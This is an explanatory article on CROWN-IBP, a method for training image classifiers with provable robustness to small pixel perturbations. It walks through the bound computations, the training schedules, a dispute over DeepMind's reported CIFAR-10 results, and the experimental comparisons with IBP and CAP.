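# CROWN-IBP: stable and efficient training of verifiably robust neural networks

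## What problem did the paper address, and how did DeepMind come to join it?

CROWN-IBP is a method for training neural networks to classify images so that, for many individual images, one can prove that no small change to the pixels will alter the network's answer. Huan Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it with co-authors from MIT, the University of Michigan, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the AI company DeepMind. They presented it at ICLR 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The name combines those of two earlier techniques for calculating limits on a network's output when its input varies within a set range. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is fast but gives loose limits, while CROWN usually gives tighter ones but is much slower.

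### Attacks, proofs and the worst case

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err. The CROWN-IBP work uses the most common formal version, in which an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary classifier that misclassified 16.66% of unmodified test images. When they attacked it within that radius, it misclassified all of them.

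Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label. A robust network needs a low worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an image can produce. Computing that maximum exactly is an NP-complete problem, so the time required can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and training would have to repeat the computation many times for every image. Practical methods therefore use an estimate, and it matters a good deal whether that estimate is too low or too high.

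Adversarial training can underestimate a network's worst-case loss. In the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed, an attack algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the loss while keeping them within the allowed range, and the network then trains on the resulting image. The loss on that image is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since PGD may miss a worse perturbation. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network and a handwritten eight. At ε = 0.1, the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation that they could find with 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that the network classified as a two.

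Certified training errs high. It computes a number that the worst-case loss provably cannot exceed, and adjusts the weights to lower that number. The three quantities always stand in this order:

loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified bound

Training a network to reduce the upper bound guarantees that the true worst-case value is no higher than that bound. Reducing the lower bound gives no such guarantee, though it may work well in practice. The drawback of certified training is that the upper bound can be so far above the true value that reducing it makes the network much less accurate.

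Proofs of this kind use margins. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class, so a ten-class problem has nine margins per image. An image counts as verified if a method can prove that all nine stay above zero for every allowed perturbation. Standard error is the share of unmodified test images that the network misclassifies, and verified error is the share of test images that the method could not verify. An image can add to the verified error because a harmful perturbation exists or because the bound on its margins was too loose to rule one out. Verified error is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case error, while the error under a PGD attack is a lower bound.

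The best CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues reported at ε = 8/255 had a worst-case error between 65.23% and 67.96%. It also misclassified 50.51% of unmodified images, a fair measure of how much provable robustness reduced ordinary accuracy in 2018. A network that they trained by Madry's method misclassified only 20.33% of unmodified images, but its error under attack was 75.95%, and they could not establish a useful upper bound on its worst-case error within their time limits.

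### Two ways of bounding a network

Much of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, the nonlinear unit in these networks, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The entire network then lies between two linear functions of the pixels, and the extremes of a linear function over a box of allowed images are easy to calculate. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter built a training method on this idea in 2018, the convex adversarial polytope (CAP). CROWN, a closely related method from the same year, chooses the lower line for each ReLU according to the range of inputs the unit can receive, which often gives tighter bounds. Zhang was the first author of the CROWN paper, and the co-authors included Cho-Jui Hsieh, also of UCLA and later the last author on CROWN-IBP.

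The method is slow because placing the lines requires knowing the range of each unit's input. It therefore has to bound every unit in every hidden layer, working back to the pixels each time, before it can bound the output. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, the first version of the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote that this could make training up to hundreds of times slower. The slowdown is large even for small networks. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the training data at 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for Madry's method and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's, even with a shortcut that Wong and colleagues had devised to speed it up. They could not run Wong and Kolter's method on their largest network.

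IBP computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its bounds are loose because it treats the neurons in a layer as though they could vary independently. For example, if two neurons both carry the value of the same pixel, between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This looseness compounds with depth, and in a network with random weights or one that has just been through ordinary training, the final intervals are very wide.

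Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev brought the interval domain into certified training in 2018, alongside more elaborate shapes for enclosing a network's activations. Early results suggested that the tighter enclosures were worth the extra computation. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind showed that plain intervals could work well at scale. They changed the loss function, merged the last layer into the margin calculation and, most importantly, raised ε slowly from zero during training, so that the weights could adapt until the intervals became tight. The best verified error in the literature fell from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Linear relaxation still did better in one setting, CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, where Wong and colleagues had reached 46.11% against 49.98% for IBP. The DeepMind paper appeared at the ICCV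 computer-vision conference in 2019 under a new title, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*.

DeepMind's team described their training procedure as fast and stable, but Zhang and colleagues disputed that it was stable. They found that training on IBP bounds alone often diverged, because the bounds are so wide at the start that they give the optimiser little useful information. DeepMind dealt with this by mixing in some of the ordinary loss, but Zhang and colleagues found the mixture tricky to balance. They proposed relying on CROWN early in training instead. To save time, they applied it only to the final margins and used IBP to compute the ranges for all the hidden layers.

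### Two versions and a disputed number

That first version went online on 14 June 2019 with six authors, none of them from DeepMind. The team trained each MNIST and CIFAR-10 model on a single consumer graphics card, and noted that DeepMind's best CIFAR-10 network had required 3,200 passes through the training data on 32 of Google's TPU processors. To guard against hand-tuning, they trained 53 models of 20 designs and reported the best, median and worst results in each group.

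At ε = 8/255, the best CROWN-IBP model in the June results table had a verified error of 70.79%, which beat every earlier method except DeepMind's 67.96%. Zhang and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's result could be reproduced only at about 71% to 72%, citing a discussion thread in DeepMind's own code repository. Their own IBP runs had given similar errors. The claim that CROWN-IBP improved on IBP for harder images therefore depended on which IBP figure one accepted, and in June nobody had explained the gap. One possible explanation was that the two teams had very different computing budgets.

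The second version, of 27 November 2019, adds two authors from DeepMind, Sven Gowal and Robert Stanforth, and notes that Zhang did part of the work as an intern there. For the main comparison, the team used DeepMind's code base, three network designs and 32 TPU cores, mainly to rule out equipment as the cause of any difference between the methods. This version also includes the previously missing explanation from the DeepMind authors that the reported network had been trained with an additional adversarial loss, computed on PGD images. Part of the remaining confusion came from the use of different verification methods. The 67.96% came from an exact solver, a form of complete verification that spends up to ten minutes on an image, while simple IBP bounds gave 68.44% for the same network.

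| DeepMind's IBP training, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Verified error, solver | Verified error, IBP bounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the extra PGD loss | 67.96% | 68.44% |
| Without it | 72.91% | 73.52% |

The extra loss term changes the result by about five percentage points, compared with about half a point for the choice of checker. Zhang's team was right in June that the published recipe fell short of the published number, and if anything they understated the gap. The loss function in Gowal and colleagues' methods section has two terms, the ordinary loss and the IBP bound on the worst-case loss, with no PGD term. They also describe training and testing their CIFAR-10 networks at the same radius, but according to the November version, the training radius was ten per cent larger. Anyone working from the main text would have lacked both details. The corrected baseline for a like-for-like comparison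 is 73.52%, though the new CROWN-IBP result of 66.94% is lower than all four numbers in the table.

The method also changed between June and November. In June the team presented it as a benefit that CROWN-IBP did not need the ordinary loss that DeepMind mixed in, but by November that loss was back as an option, weighted by κ (kappa). All the networks in the June version finished training on pure IBP bounds, while in November the networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the one setting where linear relaxation had held its lead, kept the CROWN-style bound to the end. The meaning of β (beta) changed as well, from the weight on the IBP bound in June to the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound in the published paper.

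It is unclear whether the dispute led to the collaboration. The dates fit, but Zhang may have arranged the internship before anyone argued about the number, and the two groups had plenty of other reasons to talk. Gowal and Stanforth, two of the first three authors on the IBP paper, worked on robust and verified AI at DeepMind under Pushmeet Kohli, the paper's last author. DeepMind (2019) had described that programme in a post of 28 March, less than three months before the first version of CROWN-IBP. DeepMind argued that testing a system on held-out data reveals its average performance, but that developers also need acceptable performance in the worst case, and proposed working towards this through adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification. MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* lists Kohli and Gowal among the post's authors. An interview page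 at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, lists training models to be consistent with a specification among Kohli's interests. Certified training fits that description closely, since it uses the proof that a network meets its specification to shape the weights from the beginning.

DeepMind also implemented CROWN-IBP alongside the original IBP in its public repository, *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Gowal and Stanforth committed most of the code, and the acknowledgements thank Zhang, whose team released its own version. DeepMind's repository came with trained networks to download, four from IBP and five from CROWN-IBP. One of the IBP networks, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, has a listed verified accuracy of 31.56%, or a verified error of 68.44%, and is evidently the network from the dispute. Its guarantee was sound all along, and anyone with the file could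 check it, even though the recipe in the paper's main text would not have produced that network.

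## How does CROWN-IBP compute its bounds and train a network?

For each training image, CROWN-IBP passes through the network twice. The forward pass uses interval arithmetic to find a range for every neuron, which also gives the IBP lower bound on each margin. The backward pass uses those ranges to bound each ReLU above and below with straight lines, then computes a second lower bound on each margin, which is usually tighter early in training. The loss combines the two bounds with weights that change during training.

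### The forward pass

Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Every layer except the last then applies a ReLU to each result. The bound computation starts from a box that contains every allowed image, where each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction.

To carry a box through the linear part of a layer, Gowal and colleagues track its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width of each interval:

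new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The layer transforms the centre as it would any input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction changes the result most. Subtracting the new radius from the new centre gives the lower bound l, and adding it gives the upper bound u. This takes two matrix multiplications, while working with the endpoints directly takes four. Convolutions are also linear, so the same rule covers them. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

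In the last layer, the two scores in a margin are weighted sums of the same hidden neurons, so IBP subtracts one row of weights from the other before computing bounds. A neuron that contributes equally to both scores then cancels out. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting would count that neuron's uncertainty twice.

A very small network shows how IBP can still fail. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let the two hidden units be ReLU(x + 0.5) and ReLU(x), and let the margin be the first unit minus the second, plus 0.6. The first unit ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 1, so the IBP lower bound is 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Because this bound is negative, IBP cannot verify the input. But the true minimum of the margin is 0.6, because ReLU(x + 0.5) is never smaller than ReLU(x). The IBP bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of the first unit, which occurs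 near x = −1, with the highest value of the second, which occurs at x = 1.

### Two lines around a ReLU

To avoid that mistake, a method must account for the fact that both units depend on the same x. The backward pass does so by writing the margin as a linear function of the input, which requires replacing each ReLU with something linear.

Many ReLUs need no approximation. If l is at least zero, the output equals the input, and if u is at most zero, the output is always zero. When the range crosses zero, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines, where z is the unit's input:

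upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: z if u > |l|, otherwise 0

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since these never rise above the ReLU. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), who introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, chose the one that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU. That area is l²/2 for the line z and u²/2 for the line 0, which is why the method compares u with |l|.

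CAP instead gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. The CROWN paper tested both choices on already trained networks by comparing CROWN with Fast-Lin, a method whose bounds are equivalent to CAP's. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average radius CROWN certified was 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

Anyone implementing the upper line should use the version in the main text of the published CROWN-IBP paper, because the appendix drops the minus sign from the constant term, −ul/(u − l). This term is positive because l is negative. With l = −1 and u = 1, the appendix's line equals 0 at z = 1, where the ReLU equals 1, so it is not an upper bound.

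### The backward pass

The backward pass starts with a margin written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by its lower line and each ReLU with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs, which are themselves linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. The method substitutes these functions in and repeats the procedure until the bound depends only on the pixels.

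If a is the row of coefficients on one layer's outputs, D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes chosen for its ReLUs, and W is its weight matrix, then the row of coefficients on the previous layer's outputs is aDW. The constants add up to a single number d. Each margin needs its own row of coefficients and its own choice of lines, because a neuron that raises the correct class's margin over one class may lower its margin over another.

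At the pixels, this leaves margin ≥ a·x + d for every allowed image x. To minimise the right-hand side, take the lowest allowed value of each pixel with a positive coefficient and the highest of each pixel with a negative one. If x₀ is the original image, the minimum is

a·x₀ + d − ε × (sum of the absolute values of a)

Despite its name, this procedure is separate from back-propagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. The optimiser uses back-propagation afterwards to compute how changing the weights would change the bounds.

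In the small network above, the margin adds ReLU(x + 0.5), so that unit takes its lower line. Its input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and since 1.5 is greater than 0.5, the line is x + 0.5. The margin subtracts ReLU(x), so that unit takes its upper line, which is 0.5x + 0.5. Putting these together gives

margin ≥ (x + 0.5) − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.6 = 0.5x + 0.6

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.1. This lower bound is positive, so the backward pass verifies an input that IBP could not. The bound is still well below the true minimum of 0.6, but part of the dependence on x has cancelled, which could not happen with intervals.

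IBP can also give a tighter bound than CROWN. For example, if the margin is ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.2 over the same input range, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2, which is exact because the ReLU's minimum over that range is 0. CROWN's rule again bounds the ReLU from below with the line x + 0.5, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1, so the margin's bound is −0.3 and verification fails. The line 0 would have given the exact answer, but CROWN's rule excludes it because it leaves a larger area under the ReLU. Choosing the line by area is reasonable when nothing is known about the rest of the network, but it ignores where the final minimum will fall.

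The rule also gives a looser bound than necessary in the first example, where a lower line with slope 0.5 would have raised the bound from 0.1 to 0.35. Later tools can search for better slopes. For example, auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing such bounds, offers an optimised version of CROWN alongside IBP, CROWN-IBP and ordinary CROWN. Searching during training would add computation to every step.

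### Where CROWN-IBP saves time

For a network with one hidden layer, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN give identical bounds. The inputs to that layer are linear functions of the pixels, so interval arithmetic finds their ranges exactly, and both methods use the same lines to bound the activation function.

Full CROWN and CROWN-IBP differ in deeper networks. Suppose a unit in a second hidden layer received the margin from the first example, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.6, as its input. Full CROWN would run a backward pass for that unit, find that its input never falls below 0.1, and treat its ReLU as exactly linear. CROWN-IBP would use the IBP range, −0.4 to 2.1, and bound the ReLU between two lines even though its input is always positive. This makes the final bound looser, but it is still valid, because lines that enclose a ReLU over too wide a range also enclose it over the true one.

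The saving is large because there are so many hidden neurons and so few classes. Take a network with L layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and c classes. An ordinary forward pass takes on the order of Ln² operations. To find the ranges for one hidden layer, full CROWN sends back n rows of coefficients, one per neuron, and each step through a layer multiplies two n-by-n matrices, at a cost of order n³. It does this for every hidden layer and then for the margins:

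full CROWN: order Ln²(Ln + c)

CROWN-IBP: order Ln²c

CROWN-IBP propagates only the rows for the margins backward through the network. For a network with five layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, full CROWN takes about as much computation as 5,010 ordinary forward passes, and CROWN-IBP about as much as ten, ignoring constant factors. The largest of DeepMind's three network designs for CIFAR-10 has about 230,000 hidden units. Full CROWN would have to bound all of them for every training image, while CROWN-IBP needs a backward pass for only nine margins. Because only the lower bound on a margin matters, CROWN-IBP can also skip the upper bounds that full CROWN computes, which halves the work again.

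The remaining dependence on c becomes a problem when there are hundreds of classes. Xu, Shi and colleagues later removed it by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each margin (*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, 2020).

Convolutional layers give CROWN-IBP a further advantage on graphics processors. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. It is equivalent to multiplying by an enormous, mostly zero matrix, but efficient software never builds that matrix. Full CROWN has to multiply the matrices of neighbouring convolutional layers, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no efficient GPU operation that could do this from the kernels alone. Existing programs expanded the kernels into full or sparse matrices, which used the hardware inefficiently.

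CROWN-IBP starts with a small matrix that has one row per margin, and only needs to multiply those rows by a layer's weights. Multiplying a row by W is the same as multiplying that row, written as a column, by the transpose of W. For a convolution, this is a transposed convolution, which deep-learning software can already compute quickly using the kernel unchanged. The backward pass can therefore process each row of coefficients much as the network processes an image, but in the opposite direction.

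### From bounds to a training loss

The networks train on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It depends only on the margins:

loss = log(1 + sum of exp(−margin) over the other classes)

Raising any margin lowers this loss, so computing it from lower bounds on the margins gives an upper bound on the loss for every allowed image, which is the guarantee that certified training needs. This bound may be higher than the worst-case loss even when every margin bound is exact, because the perturbation that most favours one wrong class may not be the one that most favours another.

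CROWN-IBP computes its certified loss from a weighted average of the two bounds, and then mixes in the ordinary loss on the unmodified image:

margin bound = (1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

The weighted average is also a valid lower bound. Neither bound exceeds the true minimum of the margin, so for any β between 0 and 1 their weighted average cannot exceed it either. The average is never tighter than the better of the two bounds, but changing β lets training move gradually from one to the other.

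In the first example with two classes, the IBP bound of −0.4 gives a loss of about 0.91, and the backward bound of 0.1 gives about 0.64. At β = 0.5, the averaged bound is −0.15 and the loss is 0.77. The true worst-case margin is 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.44.

Once κ is above zero, the total loss includes the ordinary loss and is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. At x = 0, for example, the margin is 1.1 and the ordinary loss is about 0.29. With κ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the total is 0.34, which is below the true worst-case loss. Including the ordinary loss does not weaken the certificates for the finished network, because verification uses only the margins.

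### Warm-up, ramp-up and the schedules

Training begins with a warm-up on the ordinary loss alone. During the ramp-up that follows, the radius ε increases from zero to its target while κ and β change linearly. Training then continues at the target radius.

Starting from ε = 0 makes the change from ordinary to certified training a smooth one. At that point the box contains only the original image, every bound equals the true margin, and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. The bounds separate as the box grows. In the small network, with x₀ = 0 and ε rising to 1, they develop as follows:

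| ε | IBP bound | Backward bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The weights are fixed here, but in training they adapt as ε rises, and a network can learn weights that make the intervals tight. β is meant to provide better bounds until the network has learned such weights. In most of the experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 over the ramp-up, so training starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and ends with IBP alone. Once β reaches 0, the program can skip the backward pass, and each remaining step takes no more computation than in IBP. The team also used plain IBP bounds to verify these networks.

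The exception is CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where β stays at 1 throughout and the final verification also uses the CROWN-IBP bound. Zhang and colleagues report no search over other values of β.

They tried three schedules for κ. The first kept it at 0, so only the certified loss counted after the warm-up. The second lowered it from 1 to 0.5, as DeepMind had done, and the third lowered it from 1 to 0. They recommend the third as a safe first choice, with a higher final value for better accuracy on unmodified images. The final value affects the result much more than the starting value.

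The lengths of the stages vary widely. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Experiments | Warm-up (epochs) | Ramp-up (epochs) | Total (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, main comparison, trained at ε = 0.4 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10, main comparison | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| MNIST, smaller networks on one GPU | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller networks on one GPU | 10 | 120 | 200 |

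The target radius in training can be larger than the test radius. For example, the main comparison uses the MNIST networks trained at 0.4 for the results at 0.2 and 0.3 as well. Gowal and colleagues had found that training at a larger radius helped robustness carry over to new images.

Long training schedules offset some of the computation saved at each step. Shi, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that IBP and CROWN-IBP usually needed hundreds or thousands of epochs to reach their best results. Current software does not always follow the original method. ADA Research's implementation keeps the κ and β weights, but its documentation, *CROWN IBP*, lists a smoother ε schedule, special starting weights and two extra loss terms as additions to the published method.

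The earlier and published versions of the paper define β in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues at first raised it from 0 to 1, whereas the published schedule lowers it from 1 to 0, but both move from the tight bounds to the loose ones. Code that combines one version's formula with the other's schedule would begin with the loose bounds and end with the tight ones. The published appendix makes this mistake more likely because it describes β as increasing, probably a leftover from the earlier version, although the same paper gives start and end values of 1 and 0.

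## What did the experiments show about accuracy, stability and cost?

The main comparison used the largest of DeepMind's three network designs, which has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues trained it with IBP and with CROWN-IBP, under each of their three κ schedules. The table shows the network with the lowest verified error for each method. All the figures come from their own runs in 2019.

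| Test radius | IBP, verified error | IBP, standard error | CROWN-IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 1.08% | 2.24% | 1.17% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.75% | 2.12% | 4.13% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 2.12% | 7.02% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 2.74% | 12.06% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 39.22% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 58.43% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
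| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 68.97% | 76.80% | 66.06% |

Training for the guarantee reduces accuracy slightly on handwritten digits and a great deal on photographs. At 8/255, the CROWN-IBP network misclassified 54.02% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 17% for the ordinary classifier that Gowal and colleagues had trained. The team could prove robustness for only a third of the test images, a verified error of about two thirds, whereas a network that gave every image the same label would have a verified error of 90%. At 16/255, where nobody had published a verified result before, CROWN-IBP's verified error was 76.80%, lower than the 78.22% that CAP had reached at 8/255.

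### How solid is the lead?

A loose verification method can make a network look less robust than it is, so some of CROWN-IBP's lead might come from the checking and not from the training. This is a particular concern at 2/255, where the team checked the CROWN-IBP networks with the CROWN-IBP bound and the IBP networks with plain IBP. The attack results rule this out at 2/255. Under a 200-step PGD attack, all three IBP networks had errors of at least 49.72%, and no verifier could bring their verified error below that. CROWN-IBP's 46.03% is an upper limit on its worst-case error. The same reasoning works at 8/255, where the IBP networks' errors under attack were at least 68.14%, but not on MNIST at 0.3 or 0.4, where the possible ranges of worst-case error overlap.

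The MNIST comparison also used unequal training schedules. For the networks trained at ε = 0.4, the team ran IBP on DeepMind's original 100-epoch schedule and CROWN-IBP on a new 200-epoch schedule. *CTBench*, a later benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, criticises this practice in certified training generally, along with poor tuning and inconsistent verification. Here it made only a modest difference, and the old schedule did not put IBP at a disadvantage, since IBP did one to two points worse on the new one. CROWN-IBP still reached 7.01% at ε = 0.3 and 12.84% at ε = 0.4 on the old schedule, both well below the IBP figures.

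At a radius of 2/255, the strongest competing method was CAP, with a published verified error of 46.11%. CROWN-IBP's error was 0.08 points lower, a difference of eight images in a test set of 10,000. When the team retrained the same network on different hardware, its verified error changed by about half a point, so this gap means very little. The paper's introduction describes CROWN-IBP as matching methods like CAP at this radius, which is fairer than the results section's claim that it outperformed CAP. The difference in standard error was clearer, with 28.48% for CROWN-IBP and 31.72% for CAP.

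Much of the gain over IBP at 2/255 seems to come from keeping the CROWN-style bound until the end of training. The published paper has no ablation of β, but the two versions together come close to one. In June, Zhang and colleagues faded the bound out at this radius, and in November they kept it. The IBP baselines are identical in the two versions, which suggests that little else changed. Among eight medium-sized networks trained with κ = 0, the median results were:

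| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Verified error | Standard error of the same network |
|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 56.41% | 44.33% |
| CROWN-style bound faded out | 53.90% | 40.07% |
| CROWN-style bound kept | 50.83% | 34.20% |

The team also changed the verification bound, which could explain part of the drop in verified error. But standard error does not depend on the verifier, and it fell by almost six points between the last two rows.

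### The trade-off controlled by κ

A higher final value of κ should give a lower standard error and a higher verified error, but the exchange rate varies widely. These are the results for the largest network when κ started at 1 and fell either to 0 or to 0.5:

| CROWN-IBP | Standard error, κ ending at 0 | Verified error, κ ending at 0 | Standard error, κ ending at 0.5 | Verified error, κ ending at 0.5 |
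|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.17% | 7.03% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 28.91% | 46.43% | 26.19% | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.27% | 67.76% | 45.47% | 69.55% |

At 8/255, the higher final κ cut standard error by nearly ten points and raised verified error by less than two. At 2/255, it cut standard error by less than three points and raised verified error by about four. On MNIST at 0.3, the ordinary loss lowered standard error without raising verified error.

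To map the trade-off at 8/255 more fully, the team trained the largest network with final κ values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, using 11 starting values for each. At a verified error of 70%, the standard error was roughly 55% with IBP and 45% with CROWN-IBP. This is probably the most useful comparison in the paper for someone who needs a fixed level of proven robustness, because a small difference in verified error corresponds to a large difference in standard accuracy.

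Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe start, but on the largest CIFAR-10 network, keeping κ at 0 throughout gave slightly lower standard and verified errors at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 8/255. The recommended schedule did better on both measures at 16/255, and on MNIST at 0.2 and above.

The trade-off also affects the comparison with DeepMind's published network for 8/255, whose training included the extra PGD loss. That network had a standard error of 50.51% and a verified error of 68.44% under IBP bounds. CROWN-IBP had a lower verified error but a higher standard error when κ ended at 0, and the reverse at 0.5. None of the three schedules in the main comparison beat DeepMind's network on both errors.

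### Stability across many networks

IBP training is unstable if a modest change in the network or the schedule can ruin the result. To test for this, the team trained 18 network designs on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and reported the best, median and worst verified errors. They also varied the length of the ramp-up, from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10.

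CROWN-IBP made the largest difference to the worst networks. These are the results with the longest ramp-ups:

| Setting | Method | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4, ten small networks, κ = 0 | IBP | 16.72% | 18.89% | 37.42% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 15.38% | 18.57% | 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, eight medium networks, κ from 1 to 0.5 | IBP | 74.84% | 75.59% | 97.93% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 73.48% | 74.69% | 76.66% |

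The IBP network with a verified error of 97.93% had a standard error of 54.12%, so it classified images about as well as the others in its group. But its intervals had stayed so wide that IBP could prove almost nothing about it. This happened even though the training loss included the ordinary loss, which DeepMind had added to stabilise training.

Failures like this were uncommon. With κ = 0, the nine small IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 all had verified errors between 72.07% and 73.88%, so CROWN-IBP had little instability to remove. Training was less stable with short ramp-ups, and with κ = 0 IBP did not converge reliably on some designs. In the June version, Zhang and colleagues found that on MNIST, with ramp-ups of 10 or 20 epochs, adding the ordinary loss also made IBP more stable, which takes less computation than a backward pass. With ramp-ups longer than 30 epochs, CROWN-IBP had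 lower verified errors than any form of IBP they tried.

The researchers also trained ten small MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP. The standard deviation of the verified error was usually 0.3 points or less, although it reached 0.9 for one network at ε = 0.2. CROWN-IBP's results were therefore repeatable, but the researchers did not report the same test for IBP, so we can't tell whether they were more repeatable than IBP's.

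CROWN-IBP had a lower verified error than IBP in 60 of the 63 comparisons in the paper's appendix, which cover DeepMind's three network designs, three κ schedules and seven radii. IBP did better in two, both with the smallest design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its verified error was 73.04% against 73.51% with κ ending at 0.5, and 72.25% against 72.47% with κ going from 1 to 0. The two methods tied at 78.71% with the same design at 16/255. IBP also did better in two of the results for the 35 smaller networks, both on MNIST at 0.4 and both by 0.12 points or less. Zhang and colleagues' claim that CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP for any network structure and any κ setting is therefore slightly too strong. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP's advantage was generally greater with DeepMind's largest design than with its smallest.

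The June version included a third dataset, Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At ε = 0.1, the median verified error of the eight larger networks fell from 23.01% with pure IBP to 21.71% with CROWN-IBP. Among the ten small networks, however, the worst verified error was slightly higher with CROWN-IBP (25.87%) than with pure IBP (25.70%).

### Overfitting at small radii

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, larger networks did worse because much of the provable robustness they learned around the training images did not carry over to the test images. CROWN-IBP's lowest verified error was 4.14% among the small networks and 5.22% among the medium ones, while CAP had reached 3.67%. One medium network, model P, had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images.

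The team's remedy was ℓ1 regularisation, which pushes the weights towards zero by adding a small multiple of the sum of their absolute values to the loss. Model P's verified error rose to 0.98% on the training images but fell to 3.60% on the test images, about the same as CAP's. Its standard error rose from 1.05% to 1.30%. At ε = 0.2 the same penalty helped less, cutting the verified error from 6.06% to 5.48%.

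Stopping earlier worked about as well. With shorter ramp-ups, which also made the learning rate drop sooner, the best verified errors were 3.55% at a radius of 0.1 and 4.98% at 0.2. The main comparison used another remedy, training at a larger radius than the test radius. This is one reason its MNIST results are much better than those of the smaller networks, which the team trained and tested at the same radius.

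### Training time

CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP. CAP took far longer on all but the smallest networks, even with the random-projection shortcut that Wong and colleagues had devised for it. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 245 | 371 | 1,708 |
| MNIST, model O | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 |
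| CIFAR-10, model B | 734 | 1,148 | 2,372 |
| CIFAR-10, model M | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 |
| CIFAR-10, largest DeepMind design, four GPUs | 40,496 | 91,288 | – |

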